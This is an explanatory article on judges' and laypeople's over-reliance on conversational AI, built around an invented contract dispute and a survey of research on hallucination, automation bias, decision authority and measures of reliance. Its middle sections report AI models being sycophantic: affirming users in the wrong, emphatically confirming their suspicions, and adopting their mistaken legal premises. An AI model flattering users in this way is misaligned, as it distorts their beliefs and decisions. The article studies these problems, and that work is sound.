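# Over-reliance on conversational AI and human decision authority in the courts

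## What are over-reliance and decision authority?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. The concept comes from research on cockpits and control rooms, and it now also applies to conversational AI systems, which answer questions and write text in dialogue and are usually built on a large language model. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes how judges in Brazil, China and the United States have begun to use software that summarises files, finds precedents or drafts documents. The law still gives the decision to the judge, but how much of it the judge actually makes depends on what happens before the judge signs it.

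In an invented case, a dairy called Halden orders a bottling line from Orsa, a machine builder. The line arrives five weeks late, and Halden sues for lost sales. Under clause 14 of the contract, a buyer can claim for delay only after giving written notice within fourteen days of the missed delivery date. The file is 900 pages long. Judge Lind, who has a dozen other cases that week, opens it and finds a two-page summary and a draft ruling, both written by the court's AI system. According to the summary, Halden never gave written notice. The draft dismisses the claim for that reason, cites three earlier judgments, and reads well.

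The summary leaves out an email on page 612, which Halden's production manager sent nine days after the missed date to complain about the delay and reserve the company's rights. A careful judge could go either way on whether the email amounts to notice under clause 14. One of the three judgments is genuine but concerns notice of defects, not notice of delay.

### How a language model produces a draft ruling

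A large language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents by having it predict the next token (a word or part of one) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice is partly random, so the same request can produce different drafts. Ferrari and colleagues consider this a particular difficulty for courts, where consistency matters.

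This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words and not necessarily the most accurate answer. This is why models hallucinate, which means they present false content, such as an invented precedent, as fact. *Promises and Perils* (Choe-Groves and Johns, 2025), written by a US federal judge and a law clerk for other judges, also attributes hallucination to the prediction of words with no built-in concept of fact. Legal citations are easy to invent because they have a very regular form (two parties, a court, a year, a number), which a model can fill in even when no such judgment exists.

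Many legal products therefore add retrieval. The software searches a database of statutes and judgments for passages that resemble the question, then adds the best matches to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This also gives the reader sources to open and check. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated less than a general chatbot, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time.

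The search can go wrong. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin et al., 2026) tested retrieval on Canadian case law with questions that a member of the public might ask. One question was about an ex-partner who kept coming back into the questioner's house even after the police had been involved. Two of the systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's home without permission, which has similar wording but is a different legal problem. Even when the search finds the right passages, the model can make claims that they don't support. In the Canadian test, the retrieved documents failed to support between 8% and 29% of the claims in the answers.

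Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight retrieval systems on EU data protection law and a national civil code. The best system made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection; the worst did so in nearly half. Later models have overtaken GPT-5, the newest model they tested, so current rates may well be lower. On data protection law, the best system's answers contained about eighteen claims on average, and only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. A reader who checks such an answer will find that nearly every statement is correct and could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

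Retrieval would probably have kept an invented judgment out of Judge Lind's draft. It does much less to prevent the use of a real judgment on the wrong point, and nothing to stop a summary from omitting an email. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no sentence to verify. For this reason, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that hallucinations will occur and focuses on showing the reader what a summary has left out or failed to support.

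Clear writing is also poor evidence that a language model's answer is correct. When a human clerk writes a clear, well-organised memo, that is some evidence that the clerk read the file, because it is hard to write clearly about a file one has not read. A language model writes equally assured prose whether or not the content is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that users consequently mistake polish for reliability. It adds that models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, which gives users less reason to check.

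### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so a person who distrusts a system may still follow its advice for lack of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

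*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI that performs worse than the person would, and under-reliance as failing to use one that performs better, as when a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. This comparison can give a different answer from a test of whether the person accepted an error they could have caught. Suppose the court's system summarises long files more accurately than tired judges do. Judge Lind is then right to use it, but she still over-relies if she signs the Halden draft without opening the file, because this summary is wrong and she could have checked it against page 612. If the email had never reached the file, her signature would still rest on a mistake, but she could not have caught it from the documents before her.

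The definition works less well for the question of whether the email counts as notice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect when there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer, and much of judges' work has no such benchmark. If Judge Lind reads the email and adopts the draft's view that it falls short of notice, nobody can mark her answer wrong, but one can still ask whether she weighed the point or merely accepted the draft's view.

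Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a faulty instruction despite evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA in the 1990s, describes an experiment that shows both kinds of error and why relying on a good tool is not a fault in itself. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half had a monitoring aid that alerted them to 94 of the events but not the other six. The gauges were always accurate, and everyone with the aid had been told so.

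The students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. But of the six events that the aid failed to flag, they missed 2.44 on average, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They relied on the aid even though they estimated its reliability at about 81%, well below the true figure.

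So these students would have given five fewer correct responses in a hundred under a rule of "never rely on the machine". With the aid, their remaining mistakes were concentrated where it failed. Judges differ from these students because they have training and a duty to give reasons. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, finds a related problem in experts as well as novices: automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to an automated task. It appears when other tasks compete for attention, and simple practice does not remove it.

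### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In a firm, the board can overrule its managers but seldom does, because the managers know more. Their better information gives them real authority. A superior who knows little about a proposal will rationally approve it for fear of picking something worse.

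In their model a principal, who holds formal authority, learns which project is best for her with probability $E$, at a cost that rises with effort. An agent learns about the projects with probability $e$ and proposes his own favourite. Let $B$ be the value to the principal of her best project, and let $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) measure how well the agent's favourite serves her, so that it is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. If she is informed, she picks for herself. If she is not, she approves the proposal. Her expected payoff is

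$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. She goes on investigating until the gain from a little more effort, $(1-\alpha e)B$, equals its cost. The better informed and better aligned the agent, the smaller that gain, and the less she looks.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $B = 1$, that effort $E$ reduces the principal's payoff by $E^2/2$, and that $\alpha$ is the chance that both sides prefer the same project. With a mediocre adviser ($e = \alpha = 0.5$), the principal informs herself 75% of the time, and the adviser's proposal settles 12.5% of cases. With a very good one ($e = \alpha = 0.9$), she informs herself 19% of the time, and the proposal settles 73% of cases. She is better off overall, but the share of cases in which she approves a proposal she would have rejected if she had informed herself rises slightly, from about 6% to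 7%. This happens even though the adviser is much better and neither party is lazy or irrational.

Overload and urgency also weaken a superior's control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many matters to supervise loses effective control over them, and that under a short deadline she investigates only cursorily or, if she trusts the subordinate enough, not at all. Courts face both heavy caseloads and time pressure. Ferrari and colleagues report that a Brazilian judge closes over 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day.

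The theory only partly applies to software. Human subordinates put in less effort when they expect the boss to overrule them, and much of the 1997 paper concerns that loss of effort, but a language model does not respond this way. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model a principal who can give a decision to a person or to an AI, and the effort at risk is the person's. When the principal wants that effort, she becomes more likely to leave the decision with the human and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

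The other, more worrying difference is that a language model that hallucinates makes a proposal even when it has no information to support it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommends no project. A proposal is therefore evidence that the agent has learned something, which is part of why approving it unread makes sense in the model.

Real authority can also shift to whoever chooses the questions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this theory to AI, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. The Halden draft addresses whether the buyer gave notice, but not whether Orsa, by promising new delivery dates, had given up its right to insist on notice. A judge who starts from the draft may never consider the second question.

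The usual answer is to keep a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. This gives the person formal authority, but according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), their approval has substance only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, they may be blamed for something they could not control, or there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one had enough knowledge or control to be fairly held responsible.

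### The steps of a ruling and the tools that enter them

Adjudication is a chain of smaller tasks, and software can enter at any of them.

| Step | What the judge does | Where a tool can enter | The Halden case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Learns what the parties claim and what the documents contain | Summaries, timelines, document search | The summary omits the email |
| Finding facts | Decides what happened | Comparison of testimony, lists of disputed points | "No written notice" becomes a finding |
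| Identifying the law | Selects the rules and precedents that apply | Legal search, similar past cases | One judgment concerns the wrong kind of notice |
| Choosing the outcome | Applies the law to the facts | Scores, proposed outcomes, warnings | The draft dismisses the claim |
| Writing reasons | Explains the ruling to the parties and to higher courts | Draft text | The reasons are ready to sign |
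| Review on appeal | A higher court examines the ruling | The same tools, used by the appeal judges | The reasons under review never mention the email |

Formal authority is mostly in the fourth row. The Halden error enters in the first row, and every later step can carry it forward even if that step is flawless on its own terms. This is presumably why the English guidance accepts AI summaries as potentially useful but also says that judges must always read the underlying documents. An appeal offers a second chance to find the email, but only if Halden's lawyers point to it or an appeal judge goes back to the file.

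Tools differ in what they give the judge. Some produce a numerical score, and the best-known example is the risk assessment tool, which uses statistics to predict whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. The score bears on a narrow question, and the judge can weigh it alongside the rest of the evidence, though the number alone gives little to argue with.

Retrieval and warning systems work from past rulings. Similar-case recommendation finds rulings that resemble the present case and shows them to the judge. A deviation warning alerts the judge that a draft ruling or sentence departs from what the system computes from similar cases. Both are part of China's smart courts programme, which builds digital and AI tools into every stage of a case and has since been copied elsewhere. Whoever selects the comparison cases partly determines the result. Ferrari and colleagues class the use of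 similar rulings as models for new ones as high-risk, above recommending applicable laws and well above flagging a claim that is out of time.

Text generators produce the summary, the legal analysis and the draft. A judge still has to write the ruling after getting a risk score, and still has to read the cases after getting a list of similar ones. A text generator can cover the first five rows of the table in one document, in the form the court will issue, so the easiest thing Judge Lind can do with the Halden draft is sign it.

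## Why do people come to depend on AI that talks fluently and seems to care?

A finished draft saves work, which is enough reason for a busy reader to accept it. Research on the general public has found other reasons, related to how AI systems talk. Most participants asked about their own lives, whereas judges decide disputes between strangers, so some findings apply to courts better than others.

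### Fluency and expressed confidence

People who cannot easily check an answer tend to go by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to test questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve the answers.

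In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine whose answers varied in how confident they sounded. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

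The effect in these experiments doesn't depend on emotion, so it could well happen to judges too. The Halden summary states without qualification that the buyer never gave notice. A warning that the search might have missed some emails would have given Judge Lind a reason to check. But she has the file and a professional duty to read it, and the participants in the experiments had neither.

### Empathy and agreement

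Many people find AI replies kinder than human ones. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals then compared the replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred the chatbot's in 79% of evaluations, and rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers whose replies were about a quarter as long, and none of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. The study is good evidence that a chatbot's text can seem caring, but it did not test whether that makes anyone rely on the chatbot.

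Warm replies are often agreeable too, which makes it hard to tell which quality wins people over. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agreeableness and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. According to the 2025 preprint of the study, the models said the writer had not behaved badly in 51% of these cases.

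The preprint also describes two experiments on how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, those who read the agreeing reply rated themselves about two points more in the right. They were also 28% less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at one point on the scale and 10% less willingness to make amends.

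In both experiments, participants rated the agreeing system's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who had talked to the disagreeing version, so they apparently did not notice the flattery. The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a single conversation is enough to make people less willing to take responsibility.

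In the live experiment, however, the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the person's conduct as unjustified, so they measured the difference between a chatbot that sided with the person and one that sided against them. An even-handed chatbot would presumably fall somewhere between the two. The "dependence" in the title is an intention to return, which people stated right after one conversation.

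The experiment with imagined conflicts also varied the tone of the AI's replies. Some sounded like a close friend and others like a machine, but the content was the same. Tone had modest effects on how people saw the AI and did not change how much they thought they were in the right. This is the study's best evidence for the more hopeful view that a chatbot can be warm and still tell people they are wrong.

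Cheng and colleagues suggest one reason agreement has this effect. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Suppose Halden's owner had described the late delivery to such a chatbot before suing. If it had sympathized about the lost sales without mentioning what Orsa might argue, the owner would have been more confident of winning but no better prepared for clause 14.

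Judges are not defending their own conduct in the cases before them. The closest equivalent would be a judge who tells the system which way they are leaning and asks for supporting reasons, which these experiments did not test.

### Attachment and heavy use

Some users come to feel that they need a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or free choice. They measured emotional dependence on a five-point scale covering distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. After the first week, the average score was only 1.45.

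In a month-long trial, people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, from about one minute a day to nearly 28, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It therefore shows that heavy use and dependence are correlated, but not whether one causes the other.

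People randomly assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, became slightly lonelier than those with free choice but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Both voices were associated with less dependence than text, although this advantage faded with longer use. These comparisons hold daily use constant, which may make the engaging voice look better than it is, because people assigned to it also talked for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text).

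The people with personal topics did not score highest, which suggests that confiding in a chatbot is not the main route to dependence. This is slightly relevant to courts, where daily use would be impersonal. But using a chatbot for a few minutes a day on set topics is very different from working through a caseload, and the scale measures distress, not whether users check the answers.

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

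In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use a chatbot outside experiments. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. One Claude model screened out irrelevant exchanges, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

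The study is about what it calls situational disempowerment, which happens when a conversation makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. One of its examples is a person who cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear. They understand the facts and know what they value, but they are short of time, so they have an AI draft a public comment and submit it even though it doesn't reflect their position.

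The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
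| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential for action distortion was the most common kind at the moderate level, where a user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions, and the rarest at the severe level. The severe rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

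Reality distortion came most often from sycophancy and rarely from outright invention. Typically a user brought a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user came back with a larger one. Claude distorted value judgments mostly by judging people's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing one side. For actions, Claude usually supplied a complete script. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and sent them with few or no changes.

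The users asked for all this and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude complies, and concludes that reducing sycophancy will help but won't be enough.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make distortion more likely but do no harm in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment, as when a user treats Claude as a romantic partner, appeared in about 1 in 1,200. Severe reliance, where the user could not get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. Severe authority projection, where people submit to the AI as a master or a divine being, appeared in 1 in 3,900. The more severe each factor was, the more often a conversation had potential for distortion.

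The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development. The figure for legal and government topics was about 3%, according to Anthropic's chart.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, often with regret. It stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. User ratings therefore miss some of the worst cases, since people who hold a false belief don't know it is false.

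Developers use ratings like these in training, so such approval could make future models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The model did not score these replies as favorably as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not reliably score them lower either.

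All the rates in the table are for the potential for disempowerment, which the researchers distinguish from harm. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential for disempowerment is always there, but a good doctor uses that position for the patient's benefit. A transcript rarely shows a user's values or what the user did next. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%.

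Those figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message seldom go back to tell the chatbot. The rates of potential could be wrong in either direction. The automated ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and rating errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the software wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the severe reality distortion count.

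The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Few of these conversations resemble a judge's work. The closest parallel is the user who asks for a complete text and sends it unchanged, which people can do without being lonely or in crisis.

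### People with legal problems

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's legal advice is no advice. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), Americans file 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one side has no lawyer. Many defendants in eviction and debt cases never appear and lose by default.

People also seem to like the advice that language models give. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 288 members of the public read legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment confirmed this. In the third, participants could tell the two apart better than chance, so the preference is not simply a failure to recognise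 machine writing. However, nobody had to act on the advice, and preferring the model's advice is a mistake only where it is worse than the lawyers'.

An AI's answer can be worse because it builds on the user's own error. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people describe their problem in everyday words or start from a popular misconception about the law, the most likely and most worrying outcome is that the model accepts the mistaken premise and reasons from it. If Halden's owner asks how much the company can claim for five weeks of lost sales, the question assumes that it can claim something, and an answer meant to help may carefully calculate the amount without questioning that assumption. The paper predicts this behavior rather than measuring it, but the prediction fits what Cheng and colleagues found about agreement.

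More Americans are now going to court without a lawyer, or "pro se". *Pro Se Automation* analysed about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share filed by people without lawyers had long been about 11%, but it rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for signs of AI writing in complaints filed without a lawyer, flagging those with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that AI models overuse. Among complaints not written on a standard form, the flagged share rose by a net 13.9% after generative AI became public. The flagged complaints did not win more often. Courts were more likely to dismiss them, and at earlier stages. AI drafting may not be the cause, because people whose claims are too weak to attract a lawyer may also be the most likely to use a chatbot.

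### How many lawsuits does AI help to write?

State courts handle nearly all American cases, and in November 2026 Stanford researchers published the first estimate of AI-assisted drafting in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that in Santa Clara County, California, hardly any of the complaints examined from 2022 appeared to have been drafted with AI, whereas over a third of those from 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share was also above a third in San Francisco, and that both figures exclude debt collection cases.

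The rise in AI use was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, 19% of self-represented complaints showed signs of AI in 2024 and 72% did in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed also showed signs of AI.

Such numbers are uncertain because legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which leaves a detector few ways to tell AI text from human writing. The Stanford team found that a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate their tools, the researchers took filings known to involve AI from a database of cases in which judges had complained of invented citations. They compared new complaints with nearly 1,000 of these filings and with others from before ChatGPT, and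 estimated how many of the new ones resembled the AI group more.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how calibration works. Suppose a detector flags 70% of the known AI filings and 10% of the old human ones. If it flags 34% of this year's complaints, the true AI share $p$ must satisfy

$$0.70\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.34,$$

which gives $p = 0.40$. The method can estimate the share for a whole court even though it cannot say who wrote any particular complaint.

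This calculation assumes that the known AI filings are typical, but they come from people who did not check their citations. People who use AI carefully and rewrite its output may leave fewer traces. If the detector caught only 40% of current AI-assisted filings instead of 70%, the same 34% would imply a true share of 80%. This is one reason to agree with the Stanford researchers, who call their estimates conservative. The calculation could also overstate AI use, because people who read a lot of AI text may begin to write like it.

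Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises related objections to using detectors in research on self-represented litigants. Detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often than other people's, and many self-represented litigants are not native speakers. In one test, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Calibration against older filings from the same courts should reduce false alarms if the mix of people filing has not changed much, but the surge in self-representation suggests that it may have.

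Even a perfect count of AI-assisted complaints would not measure over-reliance, because it would include litigants who checked every line as well as those who checked nothing. Focal News quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow outside the study, who warns that the use of AI does not indicate a document's quality. Dan Ho, a co-author of the study, thinks AI could improve complaints from people who would otherwise have hardly any access to legal knowledge. Besides invented cases, Ho worries about arguments that cite only real cases but still do not deserve to be relied on. Such arguments reach the judge, perhaps through an AI summary.

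Trials are needed to show whether AI help leaves such people better off, and one is planned. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a plan with the Los Angeles Superior Court to test AI checks for errors in eviction cases, referrals to legal help and redesigned court notices. The court would offer the help, so tenants would not have to rely on a general chatbot that may simply agree with them.

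## How is over-reliance measured, and how strong is it?

Researchers have to know when a system is wrong to tell whether someone over-relies on it, so most experiments use questions with known answers. In the standard design, a participant answers a question, sees advice that is sometimes wrong, and answers again. Ibrahim and colleagues link this design to earlier research on human advice, where "judge" means the person who receives the advice, not a judge in court.

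The two basic rates are

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}.$$

When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way toward the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}.$$

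Suppose someone first puts Halden's lost sales at €100,000, then sees an AI estimate of €200,000 and settles on €150,000. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the estimate and 1 if they had adopted it. The weight does not show whether changing the figure was a good idea, because that depends on whether the AI's estimate was right.

Two other common measures have the same limitation. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. A person who follows only good advice and a person who follows all advice can both score high.

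### A worked example

In an invented example, a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI. The AI is right on 85 of them, and the person alone would be right on 75. The person accepts 75 of the AI's 85 right answers and 9 of its 15 wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers accepted, 9/15 or 60%, and under-reliance is the share of right answers rejected, 10/85 or about 12%. Because there are only two possible answers, the person gives the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one. They are therefore right on 75 + 6 = 81 cases, which is more than they would get alone but fewer than the AI.

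Now suppose the court buys a better AI.

| | First AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI gets right | 85 | 95 |
| Right answers the person accepts | 75 of 85 | 90 of 95 |
| Wrong answers the person accepts | 9 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 12% | 5% |
| Joint accuracy | 81% | 91% |

The over-reliance rate has gone up, even though the person now accepts four wrong answers instead of nine. Joint accuracy is the relevant measure for litigants who want to know their chance of a correct ruling. But if a court defends its use of AI by pointing out that a judge reviews every draft, the over-reliance rate is more relevant, because it shows that the review catches only one error in five.

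Joint accuracy can also mislead. In both columns the person scores four points below the AI because they reject four more right answers than wrong ones. They could match the AI by accepting every answer, but their over-reliance would then be 100%. A court that judged its reviewers only by accuracy would therefore reward them for not reviewing. A better AI is also harder to beat because it leaves fewer errors to catch. The better AI here makes five errors, so someone who rejects five of its right answers cannot beat it even by catching every error.

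Researchers also differ on which cases to count, so the same behavior can produce different rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose the person in the first column had already made the same mistake as the AI on 5 of its 15 errors, and switched to the AI's wrong answer on 4 of the other 10. Over-reliance by this count is 40% instead of 60%. Suppose also that their first answer was wrong on 20 of the 85 cases the AI got right, and that they switched to the AI's answer on 10 of those. Under-reliance is then 50% instead of 12%.

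The narrower count measures what the advice changed, and the wider one measures how many errors get through. Percentages from studies that count differently are not comparable. In a court, the narrower count is usually impossible. Judge Lind reads the draft before she has formed a view of the case, so there is no first answer to use for comparison.

### Experiments with chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

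In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many people give the tempting answer without any help, so accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those puzzles, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points on the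 puzzles where people did consult it.

With a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, people were correct about 51% of the time on average, slightly more often than without it. The chatbot also raised their average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy but did not appear to make people more deferential. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. This is mildly reassuring about busy courts, although checking the Halden summary takes hours rather than seconds.

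Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, while the comparison group rejected 20.0%.

However, the paid group also did much better on a puzzle they solved without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored 19 points below that unaided level, while the comparison group scored 12 points below its own. Each person solved only one unaided puzzle, so these gaps are rough, but they suggest that faulty advice reduced accuracy in the more careful, paid group at least as much as in the comparison group. The experiment also changed pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Judges rarely get such fast feedback and usually learn of a mistake only if someone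 appeals.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report more favorable results. They analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than they were.

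People switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann also found that working well alone and working well with an AI are partly separate abilities. At least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with an AI was unrelated to how well they worked alone. A court therefore can't assume that its best lawyers will be its best reviewers of AI drafts.

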